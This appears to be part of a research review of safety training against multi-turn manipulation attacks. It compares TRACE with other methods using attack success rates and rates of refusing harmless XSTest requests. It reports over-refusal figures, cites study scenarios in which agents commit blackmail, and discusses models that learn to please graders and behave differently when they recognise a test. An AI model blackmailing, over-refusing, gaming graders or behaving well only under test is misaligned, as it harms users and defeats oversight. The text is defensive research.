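Li and colleagues trained five open-weight models on only 400 harmful requests, each with one safe and one harmful reply. Their method, TRACE, makes the safe reply more probable and the riskiest parts of the harmful one less probable. For the safe reply, TRACE compares the original model with a copy that no longer tends to refuse, and gives each token some credit for signs of refusal in later tokens.

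They then tested the models with seven kinds of multi-turn manipulation, five of them adaptive. An attack counted as successful if a judge found a failure at any turn. The mean success rate was 28.98% against TRACE, compared with 52.81% against earlier methods and 51.88% against the best earlier method for each model. TRACE had the lowest rate in all 35 combinations of model and manipulation.

Neither comparison figure describes untrained models. For four of the five models, the mean fell from 56.4% before training to 28.9% after. The paper's before-training figures for the fifth model, Qwen3.5-27B, are identical to those for Llama 3.1 8B on all seven tests, probably because of a copying error.

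Training on single exchanges doesn't automatically make a model resist multi-turn manipulation. The seven earlier methods used the same 400 examples, yet five of them left Llama 3.1 8B more vulnerable on average than before training, and all seven did so with Qwen3.6-27B. The result therefore depends heavily on how a method uses its examples, even when they are all single exchanges.

How credit was assigned within a reply was an important part of the difference. When each token of the safe reply received credit only for its own sign of refusal, the mean success rate on Llama 3.1 8B was 43.55%. Adding the next token's credit at half weight (a discount of 0.5) lowered the rate to 27.14%, but a discount of 0.9 gave 40.26%. The researchers had explored settings on this same model, so 0.5 may not be the best value elsewhere.

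Some of the added safety came from refusing more often. With TRACE's default settings, Llama 3.1 8B refused 17.23% of the harmless requests in XSTest, up from 5.48%. A milder setting reduced this to 12.15% and still held the mean attack success rate to 31.32%. The earlier method W-DOOR led to about as many refusals of harmless requests, 11.75%, but had an attack success rate of 59.28%, so more frequent refusals can't explain most of TRACE's advantage over it.

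These results weaken the case that developers need multi-turn rewards to get substantial resistance to multi-turn manipulation. On MHJ's human-written conversations, the attack success rate against Llama 3.1 8B fell from 68.0% to 22.8% with TRACE. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the same model's failure rate on MHJ fell from 62.0% to 41.5% with the rule and 28.9% with the judge. We can't rank the methods from these figures, because the two experiments used different judges and Ma and colleagues counted only failures in the final reply. But the figures provide no evidence that training on whole conversations transferred better to human manipulation. Both kinds of training also raised refusals on XSTest by 10 to 12 percentage points.

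Multi-turn rewards may still be needed, however. The strongest adaptive adversary still succeeded in 54.0% of cases on average against TRACE, and in 76.7% against Qwen3.5-9B. Training on single exchanges also can't directly teach a model to redirect a user early or to recover from its own partial concession. A useful experiment would be to train a model with TRACE first and then add either an outcome-level or a turn-level reward over whole conversations. Any further improvement would show what the multi-turn reward contributes beyond better training on single replies.

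### Longer conversations

None of these experiments shows whether resistance learned in short conversations carries over to much longer ones. Ma and colleagues used at most seven turns, and Shen and colleagues left longer conversations with several aims to future work. Tang and colleagues showed with 25-turn conversations that short tests can miss a great deal.

The bound of Li and colleagues guarantees a reduction when *Δ* > 2*ε*, a condition that doesn't explicitly include the number of turns. But they point out that coverage, transfer slack and leakage can all depend on that number. As a history grows longer, it may resemble a single training request less, which would increase the slack. In the worked example, raising the slack from 0.5 to 1 raises the limit from 31% to 49% of the budget. At 1.5, with coverage and suppression unchanged, the bound no longer guarantees a reduction.

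The most direct test would be to train models on conversations of up to seven turns and measure their failures at every turn up to fifty. This would be especially useful for comparing outcome-level and turn-level rewards, because a model rewarded only for final replies at turn seven or earlier has never been rewarded for a later one.

### Training close to the test

Wider research on training models to behave well gives another reason to distrust high scores on familiar tests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied fictional scenarios in which a model working as an agent could reach its goal through serious misconduct, such as blackmail. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced misconduct on the test only from 22% to 15%. When the replies also explained the ethical reasons for the decision, the rate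 fell to about 3%, and with more such data to about 1%.

The researchers then trained a model on conversations quite different from the test, in which the user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. This improved the test score as much as training on similar scenarios had, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The resulting model also behaved better on a broader automated assessment, while training on the similar scenarios had not reduced misconduct in separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on data that resembles a test can therefore hide a problem without solving it.

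Safe rates near 99% on familiar multi-turn manipulation techniques are weak evidence of general resistance. MHJ is more informative, but it would become less so if developers trained on similar conversations. Developers need to keep some kinds of manipulation out of training for testing, and may have to replace them as the results influence later training decisions.

Kutasov and colleagues consider it sensible to train close to the test for narrow problems, such as one particular way around a model's safety training. A developer who finds that a model fails against one technique can train on that technique, provided they don't treat the resulting score as a measure of general resistance.

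The quality of the replies in the advice data also mattered. When the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's written principles more closely, misconduct on the test was 19%. By contrast, the rule of Ma and colleagues rewards a correct decision whatever reasons the model writes before it. Rewarding better reasons might improve transfer, but it would require a judge and give the model another way to please one. Most experiments in *Teaching Claude Why* used supervised training, so their results may not apply directly to training with a reward.

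### More varied training

One way to improve transfer is to vary the training conversations. Kutasov and colleagues found that even superficial variety can help. Their earlier reinforcement learning on harmful requests had used almost entirely ordinary chat. When they kept the users' requests the same but added descriptions of tools the model didn't need and made the opening instructions more varied, misconduct in the agent scenarios fell substantially.

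Variety may also have the unwanted effect of encouraging models to please the grader. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as pleasing the grader. A habit that helps only with one kind of manipulation earns no reward in the other environments, while pleasing the grader can earn reward in all of them.

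*Physics of RL*, a forum post, reaches a similar hypothesis with a toy model. In the model, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at the start. Each tenfold drop in its initial probability multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor. The toy model doesn't show how much variety would make reward-seeking dominate in a real assistant.

Kutasov and colleagues and Apollo Research study what models learn from the content and variety of training. Neither compares turn-level with outcome-level reward, and the same risks could arise with either.

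Reward-seeking makes transfer results harder to interpret. A model that has learned to satisfy graders could resist new topics and new kinds of manipulation whenever it recognises a safety test, but behave differently with a real user. More test sets of the same sort wouldn't reveal this. Researchers could adapt Højmark and colleagues' test to manipulation. If the safe rate changes greatly with what the model believes its grader rewards, much of the apparent resistance depends on the grader.
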